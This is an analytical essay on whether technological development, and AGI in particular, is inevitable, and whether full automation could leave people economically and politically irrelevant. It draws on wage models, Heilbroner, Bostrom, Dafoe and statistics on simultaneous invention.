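# Whether Technological Development Is Inevitable, and Whether AI Could Make Humans Economically or Politically Irrelevant

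## The two questions and how they are linked

Technological inevitability is the idea that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever particular people, companies or governments decide. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but some writers now apply it to AI and hold that machines able to do all human work are bound to come. Others warn that such machines would leave most people without economic value and, later, without political influence.

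These claims answer different questions. One is whether human choices make any real difference to which technologies exist, and the other is what happens to people in an economy that does not need their work. In public debate, people tend to combine the two claims into a single argument, which has four steps when written out in full.

1. People will build AI that can replace human workers, whatever anyone chooses.
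2. Once such AI exists, human labour is worth little.
3. People whose labour nobody needs lose their political influence.
4. The result is a civilisation no longer run by humans, or for humans, as we know them.

Only the opening claim is an unconditional forecast. The rest are conditional and could all be true even if nobody ever builds the machines.

Accepting one step does not require accepting the next, and writers accept them in different combinations. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) asserts that AI will replace human workers whatever anyone does. Its writers, whose company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, welcome this because they expect medical cures and great wealth to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for the steps from lost work to lost power, but treats the outcome as a danger and looks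 for ways to avert it. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Newspapers often use the term for systems that outperform people at most tasks, as The Indian Express does in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The argument depends on a stronger definition, under which AI can do all economically valuable human work, including physical work. If AI could do only most tasks, people would still have the remaining ones, which might pay well.

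Firms also may not use AI for every task it can do. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that AGI could in principle perform from the share that firms actually hand over after considering cost, profit and the difficulty of reorganising. The paper also assumes that only living labour creates new value, a Marxian premise that few mainstream economists share, but the distinction is useful without it.

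Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. In practice, this means chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. Every hour of machine labour uses compute, so the price of compute largely determines the price of that labour.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the difference between assisting a worker and replacing one with the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner and a robotic arm that picks up rubbish both assist, because somebody still has to be in the room, and cleaning a thousand rooms still takes many hours of human work. A humanoid robot that cleans the room alone replaces the person, and a factory can make a thousand of them. The test is whether more output still takes more human hours. A machine that only assists can still put people out of work, since a good vacuum cleaner may let one cleaner do the work of two.

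The line is harder to draw with software. Most economic models treat AI as a tool that people operate, and assume that human judgement limits how much they get out of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that systems able to plan and act on their own take over part of that judgement, leaving human checking as the scarce input. A programmer who can check a few lines of machine-written code in seconds is plainly using a tool. But if a manager signs off a month of machine work that she has no time to follow, it is hard to say which side of the line her firm is on.

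A wage is the price of a given amount of somebody's work. In the textbook account, which *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) adopts, competition between employers pushes the wage towards the worker's marginal product, meaning the value that one more hour of work adds to output:

w = ∂Y/∂L

Here Y is output and L is the quantity of labour. Skill and effort count only to the extent that output would fall without the last hour of labour.

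Whether AI raises or lowers the wage then depends on how human and machine labour combine. That paper's wage equation treats AI as assistance by multiplying the two, so each added unit of AGI labour makes an hour of human work more productive and raises the wage. If the two kinds of labour simply add up, as they do when a machine can take over the same job, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost. If a machine does an hour's bookkeeping for two dollars, an hour of human bookkeeping will also earn about two dollars, however good the bookkeeper. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more general equation, in which wages fall if AGI is a strong substitute for people, and people can share the gains if it complements them.

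Two dollars an hour may be below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can live, and nothing in the equation keeps pay above that level. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes the bad case, in which AI labour floods the market and human wages drop below subsistence. The subsistence wage could also rise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive just as pay was falling.

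Labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, or wL/Y. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States, where it has been stable for over a century. A falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling pay. If output grew a hundredfold while total pay stayed the same, the share would drop from 60% to 0.6%, but the average worker would earn as much as before. In the model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), when automation outpaces capital accumulation by enough, the wage settles at a constant positive level while the labour share goes to zero. That wage could be above or below subsistence.

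### Irrelevance, and what people confuse it with

People are economically irrelevant if production would lose little or nothing were they to stop working. This is different from unemployment, in which some people want work and cannot find it, while the economy may still depend entirely on those who have it. If everyone stayed home from work for a month today, the result would be a catastrophe, even in a country where a quarter of the workforce had no job. People could also have jobs and still be economically irrelevant. A law requiring a human signature on every contract, for example, could keep millions of people in paid jobs in an economy that would run just as well without them.

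Unemployment and irrelevance are easily confused. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, under the heading of mass unemployment, warns of people "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value". Losing a job does not make anyone irrelevant in that sense, because a laid-off worker still has a vote and usually some prospect of being useful to another employer.

Economic irrelevance is also different from poverty. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people keep their wealth or even grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy by economic measures. Someone with shares in a chip company or a generous basic income from the state could be economically irrelevant and very comfortable, whereas a coal miner in 1850 was poor but indispensable. Government payments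 can therefore relieve poverty without making people any more relevant to the economy.

People are politically irrelevant when what most of them want or do no longer affects how they are governed. This can happen without economic irrelevance, since slaves and serfs did essential work for centuries and had almost no say. The four-step argument adds the claim that people who are no longer needed eventually lose whatever say they have.

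Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence that happens as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. They think it could plausibly end in human extinction, but for that to happen, the economy would also have to stop supplying what people need to survive, with nobody able to make it supply them again. They would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Readers who take that phrase to mean only extinction will think the paper's argument is more alarming than it is.

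### Where the chain can break

Human cloning is the usual example of a technology that people could develop and have not. Barnett and colleagues concede that it looks like an exception, but argue that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage, so it proves little about technologies with immediate benefits. Even if governments managed to treat AGI as they have treated cloning, the claims about wages and power would be unaffected, because they concern what would happen if AGI were built. Luke Drago makes a milder case against inevitability in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. He rejects total determinism and defends differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that safer or more useful ones arrive first.

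Human labour might keep its value even after very capable AI arrives. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves this for a simple economy in which output depends on mental and physical work together:

Y = A · X_c^(1−β) · X_p^β

X_c is the quantity of mental work, X_p is the quantity of physical work, A measures productivity, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of physical work. If compute grows without limit, so that machines do all the mental work, but one essential physical task remains that no amount of compute can perform, then human labour limits physical work and labour's share of income settles at β. If β is 0.2, workers receive a fifth of all income forever, whatever the size of the economy.

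The result depends on the form of the equation, which keeps the share of income going to physical work constant however abundant mental work becomes. A reader could also object that a machine unable to do an essential task is not AGI, so the example belongs in a discussion of whether AGI will arrive. Chess avoids that objection, because a phone plays better than any grandmaster and people still pay to watch grandmasters. But the chess example doesn't show how many people could earn a living from that kind of demand.

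People can keep political influence after they stop working. Politicians in most democracies court pensioners, for example, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might still receive income from capital or redistribution after labour's share of income had dwindled. In principle, they could keep their votes too. The analogy with pensioners has an obvious weakness, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs for taxes and for its army. No state has yet had to decide how to treat a population it does not need at all.

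How humans lose influence also matters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, take over nearly all valuable work, and come to outnumber humans first as consumers and then as electoral constituents. Humans in that scenario lose power in large part because someone gave robots political standing. A country with the same economy could refuse to do so and end up with a different parliament.

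Finally, most people could lose both their economic and their political power while humans still controlled the world. A small group that owned the machines, or a dictator with an automated police force, would presumably rule for their own benefit. For nearly everyone else this might be as bad as rule by machines, or worse, but it would be a familiar kind of regime using new technology. The phrase "humans as we know them" is also ambiguous, because people might change themselves. Barnett and colleagues look forward to longer lives and heightened cognition, and a society could vote for both while its citizens remained fully in charge.

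### Why the matter is live in 2026

AI developers now report that AI does a growing share of the research used to develop new AI. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving markedly faster than a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, human researchers remain in control and AI mainly assists them, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

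Some of the same developers want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, agreed with him. OpenAI also temporarily paused training of its most capable systems. It had resumed by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

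None of this settles whether AGI is inevitable, because believers in inevitability already allow for delay. Barnett and colleagues say that barriers can slow a technology but cannot prevent it. A lasting stop would be evidence against their view, but few people who run AI companies are proposing one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop infeasible and undesirable. He also insists that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices made by AI's builders and the societies that govern it.

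## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Barnett and colleagues call the full automation of work inevitable without giving a date. Others use the word to mean that a technology will arrive soon, or that everyone will have to use it. The word covers at least five claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

Suppose somebody in 1890 had called the flying machine inevitable. She might have meant any of these:

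- **Capability:** people would some day fly in powered machines.
- **Order:** powered flight would have to wait for light engines.
- **Date:** it would happen before 1910.
- **Form:** the machine would have fixed wings and a propeller.
- **Use:** armies would drop bombs from it.

All of this came true, but she could easily have been right about flight and wrong about the propeller or the bombs. Claims that technologies must arrive in a certain order are also weaker than they look, because a fixed order does not guarantee that any of them will arrive. Flight would have had to wait for light engines even if nobody had ever flown.

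Whether a technology seems inevitable also depends on how narrowly people describe it. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. In 1890, a bet that people would fly would have been much safer than a bet on any one of the 21 methods.

### Heilbroner's two questions

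Heilbroner asked whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order. The second question came from Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists.

He cautiously concluded that technologies develop in a set order. He thought that societies had to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. He noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology seldom leaps ahead. Nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. His better argument is that knowing how a machine works is not enough to build it until other industries can supply the parts. Hero of Alexandria invented a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large, accurately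 cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit.

He applied this sequence only to societies that want to originate and apply productive technology, so a country that buys solar panels without ever having built a steam engine is not a counterexample. He refused to give timetables, although he believed that many scientists could predict general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. He also admitted that his evidence was not proof, because it is easy to look back at a series of events and decide that each one caused the next.

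The argument from prerequisites supports an order between two technologies only when one depends on the other. Barnett and colleagues use the same idea when they describe technology as a dependency tree, in which telescopes must wait until somebody can grind lenses. But Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that defences against cyberattack do not have to come after the attacks. If ten inventions become possible at once and none requires any other, people could make them in 3,628,800 (10!) different orders. The same incentives might still lead people to follow the same order every time, but that needs a separate argument.

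Heilbroner was less sure that technology determines social order. Steam factories, unlike hand-mills, needed workers who came to one place and kept the machines' hours, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran much the same kind of industry as capitalist countries under a very different system. Engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled for what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism". On this view, technology strongly shapes how people organise production but leaves much of politics open. He was sure that the computer age would have technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not tell whether it would be capitalist or communist.

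He also thought determinism was mainly a problem of one historical period. In a market economy with weak public control, technology seems to develop by itself because nobody is guiding it. If he was right, determinism could be roughly true of the nineteenth century and become false once governments learned to direct technology.

### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes that people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He calls this claim, which is only about capabilities, the Technological Completion Conjecture.

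Bostrom's conjecture allows a capability to arrive by any route, early or late. If governments withhold funding from a line of research, he expects people to reach the same capability later by a less direct route. Or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes little effort. He even allows that a rerun of human history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow succession of inventions.

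Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could and research in general continues. For example, it would be a counterexample if every country permanently gave up AGI but carried on with the rest of science, and nothing else could do what AGI does. Human extinction would not be a counterexample, because the conjecture applies only if development does not cease.

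The conjecture is very hard to test because it has no deadline. If people had known how to build something for a thousand years and still had not built it, a defender could reply that research was not over yet. Such a long delay could make the conjecture less plausible, but no observation at a particular date could refute it. Bostrom does not treat it as established, and suggests that someone who finds the general idea plausible could look for exceptions.

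The conjecture also does not imply that people will use the capabilities they obtain, as Bostrom notes. A civilisation that knew how to automate every job but left most of them to people would still satisfy it, so the conjecture is poor support for the forecast that AI will replace human workers.

### Choice and pattern at different scales

Scholars who study the history of particular inventions tend to reject determinism. Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject at Cornell. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his department there thought nobody serious defended determinism. The department's approach, social constructivism, explains machines by the ideas and decisions of the people involved. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing visions of what a bicycle should be, and nothing guaranteed its present shape.

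Dafoe distinguishes several views that are called determinist. One is that people build political aims into physical things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that let cavalry reach rioters quickly. Another is technological momentum, which makes a city built around cars hard to turn back into a city for walking. The political theorist Langdon Winner worried that the unintended consequences of technology carry societies in directions nobody chose. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s went further and treated technology almost as an agent with its own will. The last view concerns long-run trends, such as faster transport and taller buildings, which seem to continue whoever is in charge.

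Only some of these views support inevitability. Momentum, for instance, makes early choices last, so a different early choice might have lasted too. Dafoe accepts that momentum exists but suspects people often exaggerate it, because costs and benefits would probably have led to the same technology anyway.

Dafoe also noticed that researchers who look closely at individuals usually find people making choices, while those who compare centuries usually find broad patterns. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes ripples, others show that thrown rocks make waves, and another observes that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. They can all be right. He thinks military and economic competition shapes the broad pattern of technological development, as the moon shapes the tides.

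The comparison is less helpful for periods of intermediate length. Twenty years of AI development is too long to explain by what happened in a few meetings and too short to treat as a trend over centuries. A few companies build the most capable systems, so their decisions might matter much more than decisions about early bicycles did.

Dafoe does make a claim about dates for AI. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, long before they could afford enough compute to get much use from it. Once compute was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to make the breakthrough before long. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

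This window shifts with the price of compute, which depends partly on how much people invest. Drago argues that choices brought AGI decades closer. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and donors backed OpenAI without expecting a return. As evidence, he says experts' estimates of the time left until AGI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But experts may have shortened their estimates because their earlier ones were wrong, not because anyone's choices changed the date.

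### Whether the Mechanize thesis could be wrong

Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that, whatever people choose now, humanity is bound to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", by much the same route. This claim covers which capabilities humanity gains, the order in which it gains them and, on a natural reading, the form the technologies take. It leaves the dates open, since they compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but never stop from reaching the valley floor.

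Later they defend a narrower thesis, that people cannot forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages. They can therefore set aside nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would come slowly. For AI, they add a claim about use, that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs.

The table sets these theses beside the other positions. "Open" means that the position does not commit its holder either way.

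| Position | Capability | Order | Date | Form | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbroner | Only where a society pursues it | Fixed for productive technology | Open | Broad stages, not designs | Shapes work more than politics |
| Bostrom | Yes, unless development ceases | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Dafoe | Likely if it gives an advantage | Complex technologies come later | Within a window, for AI | Contingent in detail | Competition presses others to adopt |
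| Barnett and colleagues, broad thesis | Yes | Roughly fixed | Open | Roughly fixed | Open |
| Barnett and colleagues, narrow thesis applied to AI | Yes | Open | Open | Systems that replace workers | Virtually all jobs |

Drago rightly objects that Mechanize has narrowed its claim, and evidence for one thesis does not support the other. Barnett and colleagues support the broad thesis with cases such as the telephone, which two inventors tried to patent on the same day. That is little evidence about whether rival states could jointly give up something they all wanted. For the narrow thesis, they cite nuclear weapons and encryption software, which spread in the 1990s despite American restrictions. Still, the change weakens their argument less than Drago suggests, because the word "roughly" left room for exceptions from the start and their case about AI depends only on the narrow thesis.

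Drago's more serious objection is that nothing could refute the narrow thesis. If people develop a technology, its advantage must have been decisive, and if they don't, it must not have been. This objection would succeed if the outcome were the only way to judge the advantage, but Barnett and colleagues supply two tests that anyone can apply beforehand: whether a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and how soon the benefits arrive. For example, an economist can compare the costs of nuclear and coal electricity without knowing which kind of power station a country later built.

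The essay doesn't specify how many years count as quick, or how long people must do without a technology before this counts as more than a delay. Even a century-long ban on AGI could therefore count as a delay. The thesis is testable in principle, but only if someone sets these numbers first.

The broad thesis is easier to test. It would be hard to defend if societies often went centuries without making a useful technology they had the means to make, or if isolated societies regularly made independent inventions in different orders. Drago's counterexample is the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. A single case is weak evidence against a claim about what is "roughly" true. A defender could also reply that the Aztecs did invent the wheel, but would then be giving up the claim that societies use the capabilities they develop.

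A technology would have to meet stricter conditions to count against the narrow thesis. Governments or companies must have judged it decisive in advance, several of them must be able to afford it, and it must have no close substitute. All of them would have to forgo it for a period that both sides of the argument had agreed on beforehand, say fifty years. Barnett and colleagues have already put AI among the technologies with overwhelming advantages, so if AGI became affordable and everyone left it unbuilt for that long, they could not fairly refuse to count it as a counterexample. However, a test that takes fifty years cannot help anyone decide what to do now.

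Their claim about use could be wrong even if the technology arrived. If AGI existed and cost less than human workers, but firms still employed people in most jobs decades later, full automation would not have been inevitable.

### Inevitability without fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that something will happen whatever anyone does. An event can be practically certain without being fated. London will almost certainly have fresh bread tomorrow morning, but only because bakers will get up in the night to make it.

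The incentives that Barnett and colleagues describe can only work through people's choices, though they often write as if choices made no difference. Engineers and investors build AI because they expect to gain from it. The essay ends with a job advertisement inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this inconsistent, because people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring one about.

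Someone can consistently believe that a technology is inevitable and still work to build it, if she thinks it is certain because enough people will work on it, or if she wants it sooner. Mechanize's founders want full automation sooner because they hope it will lead to cures for people alive today. But they must then accept that their own choices affect when it arrives, and the timing may affect much else.

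A determinist can still hold people responsible for how a transition goes. *Water Above the Ocean*, in which a self-described "technodeterminist" replies to the Mechanize essay, uses the end of the British Empire as an example. It argues that Canada and India were both bound to become independent. Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The reply adds that faster automation gives society less time to prepare, so those who speed it up should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

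It is also easy to overlook that people acting together may be able to stop a technology that none of them could stop alone. London still has bread if one baker stays in bed, and one engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize will not prevent AGI. If all the engineers refused, they might prevent it, although getting them all to do so might be impossible in practice.

Some critics worry that talk of inevitability becomes self-fulfilling, because citizens who believe that AGI is coming stop imagining alternatives. Dafoe argues in the interview with 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history need an accurate model of what is possible. Otherwise, opposing pressures in the system will cancel out their effort. A campaigner who took his advice and believed AGI was inevitable might stop trying to prevent it and instead try to influence when it arrives and who controls it. But if she were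 wrong, she would have given up on prevention while it was still possible.

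## Whether different histories lead to the same technologies

Barnett and colleagues treat technological development as path-independent, meaning that it reaches the same end state whatever route it takes. Their opponents think it is path-dependent, meaning that early, sometimes small, events determine the outcome. Nobody can rerun history to settle the question, but historians can examine inventions that several people made separately, and societies that had no contact with one another. Economists have also studied rival designs to see whether the better one won or just the earlier one.

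### Inventions that need other inventions

Besides the steam engine, Heilbroner gives Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator as an example of a machine that couldn't be built until other industries had developed. Babbage designed it in the 1820s and never finished it. Heilbroner adds that the supporting industries need capital. Only a society that has saved and invested for a long time can afford separate trades of toolmakers, founders and instrument makers, so a poor society can't skip straight to advanced machines, however clever its engineers are.

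Babbage is a less clear example of a missing prerequisite than he seems, because he may have lacked money and patience more than good parts. In 1991 the Science Museum in London built one of his later designs to the accuracy that Victorian workshops could have achieved, and the machine worked. People looking back at a failed machine can easily mistake a shortage of funds for a missing prerequisite.

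Heilbroner also suggested, very tentatively, that scientific understanding developed in roughly the same order in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and modern Europe. But these cases were not all independent, since Arab scholars translated Greek works and Europeans later translated Arabic ones.

Prerequisites rule out some histories, but they don't explain why people would take a technological step as soon as it becomes possible. For that, Barnett and colleagues rely on how often several people have taken the same step at about the same time.

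### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing of each other's work, found the same way to make aluminium cheaply. They dissolved aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Smelters still use this process.

Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany built jet engines separately and at nearly the same time in the 1930s. Barnett and colleagues say both engines first ran in the spring of 1937, while Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives 1938 for von Ohain and 1939 for Whittle.

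The telephone is the most famous case, but a weaker one. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in progress. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. But Gray accused Bell of stealing his idea, and if he was right, the two inventions were not independent. Mental Floss reports that the physicist Benjamin Brown compared the two men's letters and notes in 2020 and found that Bell had the idea a month before Gray.

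Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, 2010). They found 148, according to AcaWiki's summary of their 1922 paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

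Robert Merton, another Columbia sociologist, published a longer list of about 260 cases in 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the facts were easy to find in diaries, letters, notebooks and scientific papers. He called these cases "multiples" and thought that they were the normal pattern and that a discovery with only one discoverer needed explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton's explanation was that most single discoveries would have been multiples if the discoverer had not published first. Scientists worry a great deal about being first, which would be odd if nobody else were likely to find the same thing.

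Merton still thought that genius makes a difference. He thought that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a whole group of them. If so, the death of one exceptional person could delay many discoveries without preventing any.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same date, because Héroult independently invented the same process. But both men belonged to the same industrial civilisation. They could read the same chemistry, and both depended on the powerful electric generators that manufacturers had recently learned to build. Their case is therefore little evidence of what would have happened if chemistry had developed late or nobody had built generators. The same limitation applies to almost all the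 pairs on lists of simultaneous inventions, because they come from one connected history.

### What chance alone would produce

Long lists of multiple discoveries could also arise by luck. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Some apples are grabbed by two or three men and many by only one, while more than a third stay on the tree. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Simonton fitted the same model to such lists.

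The model assumes that the number of people who make a given discovery in some period follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare events that happen independently. If m is the average number of discoverers, the probability that exactly k people make the discovery is:

P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!

Nobody can count the discoveries that nobody made. But the model gives a way to estimate them from doublets, which have two discoverers, and triplets, which have three:

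P(2) / P(3) = (m²/2) / (m³/6) = 3/m

The breakdown usually quoted from Merton's 1961 paper has 179 doublets and 51 triplets. That is a ratio of about 3.5, so m is about 0.85. The probability that nobody makes a possible discovery in the period is then e^(−0.85), or about 43%.

| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Number the model predicts | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 490 | Unknown |
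| 1 | 36% | 419 | Not listed |
| 2 | 16% | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 4% | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2 | 6 |

On these figures, only about 37% of the discoveries that people did make were multiples, meaning that they had more than one discoverer. Even if researchers came upon discoveries at random and missed more than two in five of them, someone could still compile a list much like Merton's. The list is therefore poor evidence that any particular discovery had to happen when it did.

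It also isn't evidence that people would never have made these discoveries. If researchers kept searching at the same rate, 43% of possible discoveries would remain unmade after one period, 18% after two and about 3% after four. Chance would determine the order and dates, but researchers would eventually make nearly all of them.

That depends on people continuing to search. If half as many researchers were looking, m would fall to about 0.43 and they would miss 65% of discoveries in the first period. Merton made a similar point about research funding. He wrote that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people must work on a problem before one of them is likely to solve it. If a government paid only one team to work on each problem to avoid waste, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not happen for a long time.

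The 43% is a rough estimate. A compiler is more likely to hear of a discovery made by three people than one made by two, so Merton probably left out more doublets than triplets. Correcting for this would lower m and raise the share of missed discoveries. But publication makes m look too low, because it stops rivals who would soon have succeeded. The model also predicts too few discoveries with four or five discoverers. Some problems probably attract many more people than others, in which case no single value of m is right.

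A better method is to start with all the discoveries in a field and count how many had more than one discoverer. The economist Matt Clancy gathers several such studies in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through on average, and so puts the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists usually deposit their models of proteins in a database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. That happened for 2.9% of proteins. The rate was far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from roughly that period.

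If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Most papers are therefore probably not inevitable on any timescale their authors would care about. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of similar proteins in the database received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that an idea is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main developments in science and technology would survive changes in history, while the smaller developments that follow from them depend on which history occurs.

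Potter looked only at famous inventions and found much higher rates. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 cases, or 38%, more than one had succeeded or come close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, goes further, claiming that separate teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support that claim, though historians may have failed to record some rival attempts.

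Some inventions could more easily have never been made than others. Lemley writes that true single inventions often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Clancy worries about ideas whose importance is obvious only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes discoveries like this, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of independent discovery by more than one person. But he did not count them separately and calls this weak evidence.

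### Societies that developed apart

Societies that had no contact provide a better test, because they could not have learned from each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency and officials who collected taxes. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

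These similarities are impressive, but listing them leaves out the differences. The Spanish had iron, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of them. The Inca governed millions of people using records kept on knotted cords, without a writing system like those of Europe or Mexico. Anyone who predicted that a large state must have a way to keep records would have been right about the Inca, but wrong if they had also predicted ink and paper.

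The order of inventions also varied. People in the Near East smelted copper for more than a thousand years before they began to write, whereas people in Mexico and Central America wrote for about a thousand years before they worked metal. Hunter-gatherers in Japan made pottery thousands of years before anyone there farmed, while the first farmers in the Near East managed without pottery for more than a thousand years. Writing does not need copper and pottery does not need farming, so either could come first. These few cases count against the claim that humanity would develop technologies in roughly the same order, at least where one technology does not depend on another.

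Drago's counterexample was the Aztecs, who had wheeled toys but no carts. Archaeologists in Mexico have found such toys, small clay animals with axles, many of them centuries older than the Aztec empire. A defender of path-independence can reply that carts lacked a prerequisite, because Mexico had no horses or oxen to pull them. Much of the country was also mountainous, and porters and canoes already carried goods well enough.

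That reply doesn't explain why nobody made a wheelbarrow, which needs no animal. But even Europeans, who had used carts for thousands of years, didn't commonly use wheelbarrows until the later Middle Ages, about a thousand years after the Chinese began using them. People can evidently go a very long time without a simple and useful device. The toys support Barnett and colleagues on capability, because people on both sides of the Atlantic discovered that wheels roll, but they support Drago on use.

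Wars have also separated scientists who used to work together. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%. A comparison of paper titles showed that the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended.

American and Soviet mathematics diverged for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and none of the Americans he asked could help. When the Cold War ended, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. But Clancy sees no clear sign that Soviet ideas transformed the quality of American mathematics as a whole. The two sides may have missed many of each other's results but still had most of the important ones in common.

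### How a small lead can settle the outcome

The case for path dependence is strongest where people must choose between rival designs. In a 1989 paper, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance could decide the winner even if every buyer acted sensibly. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For example, engineers learn from earlier installations, and a common machine is easier to repair.

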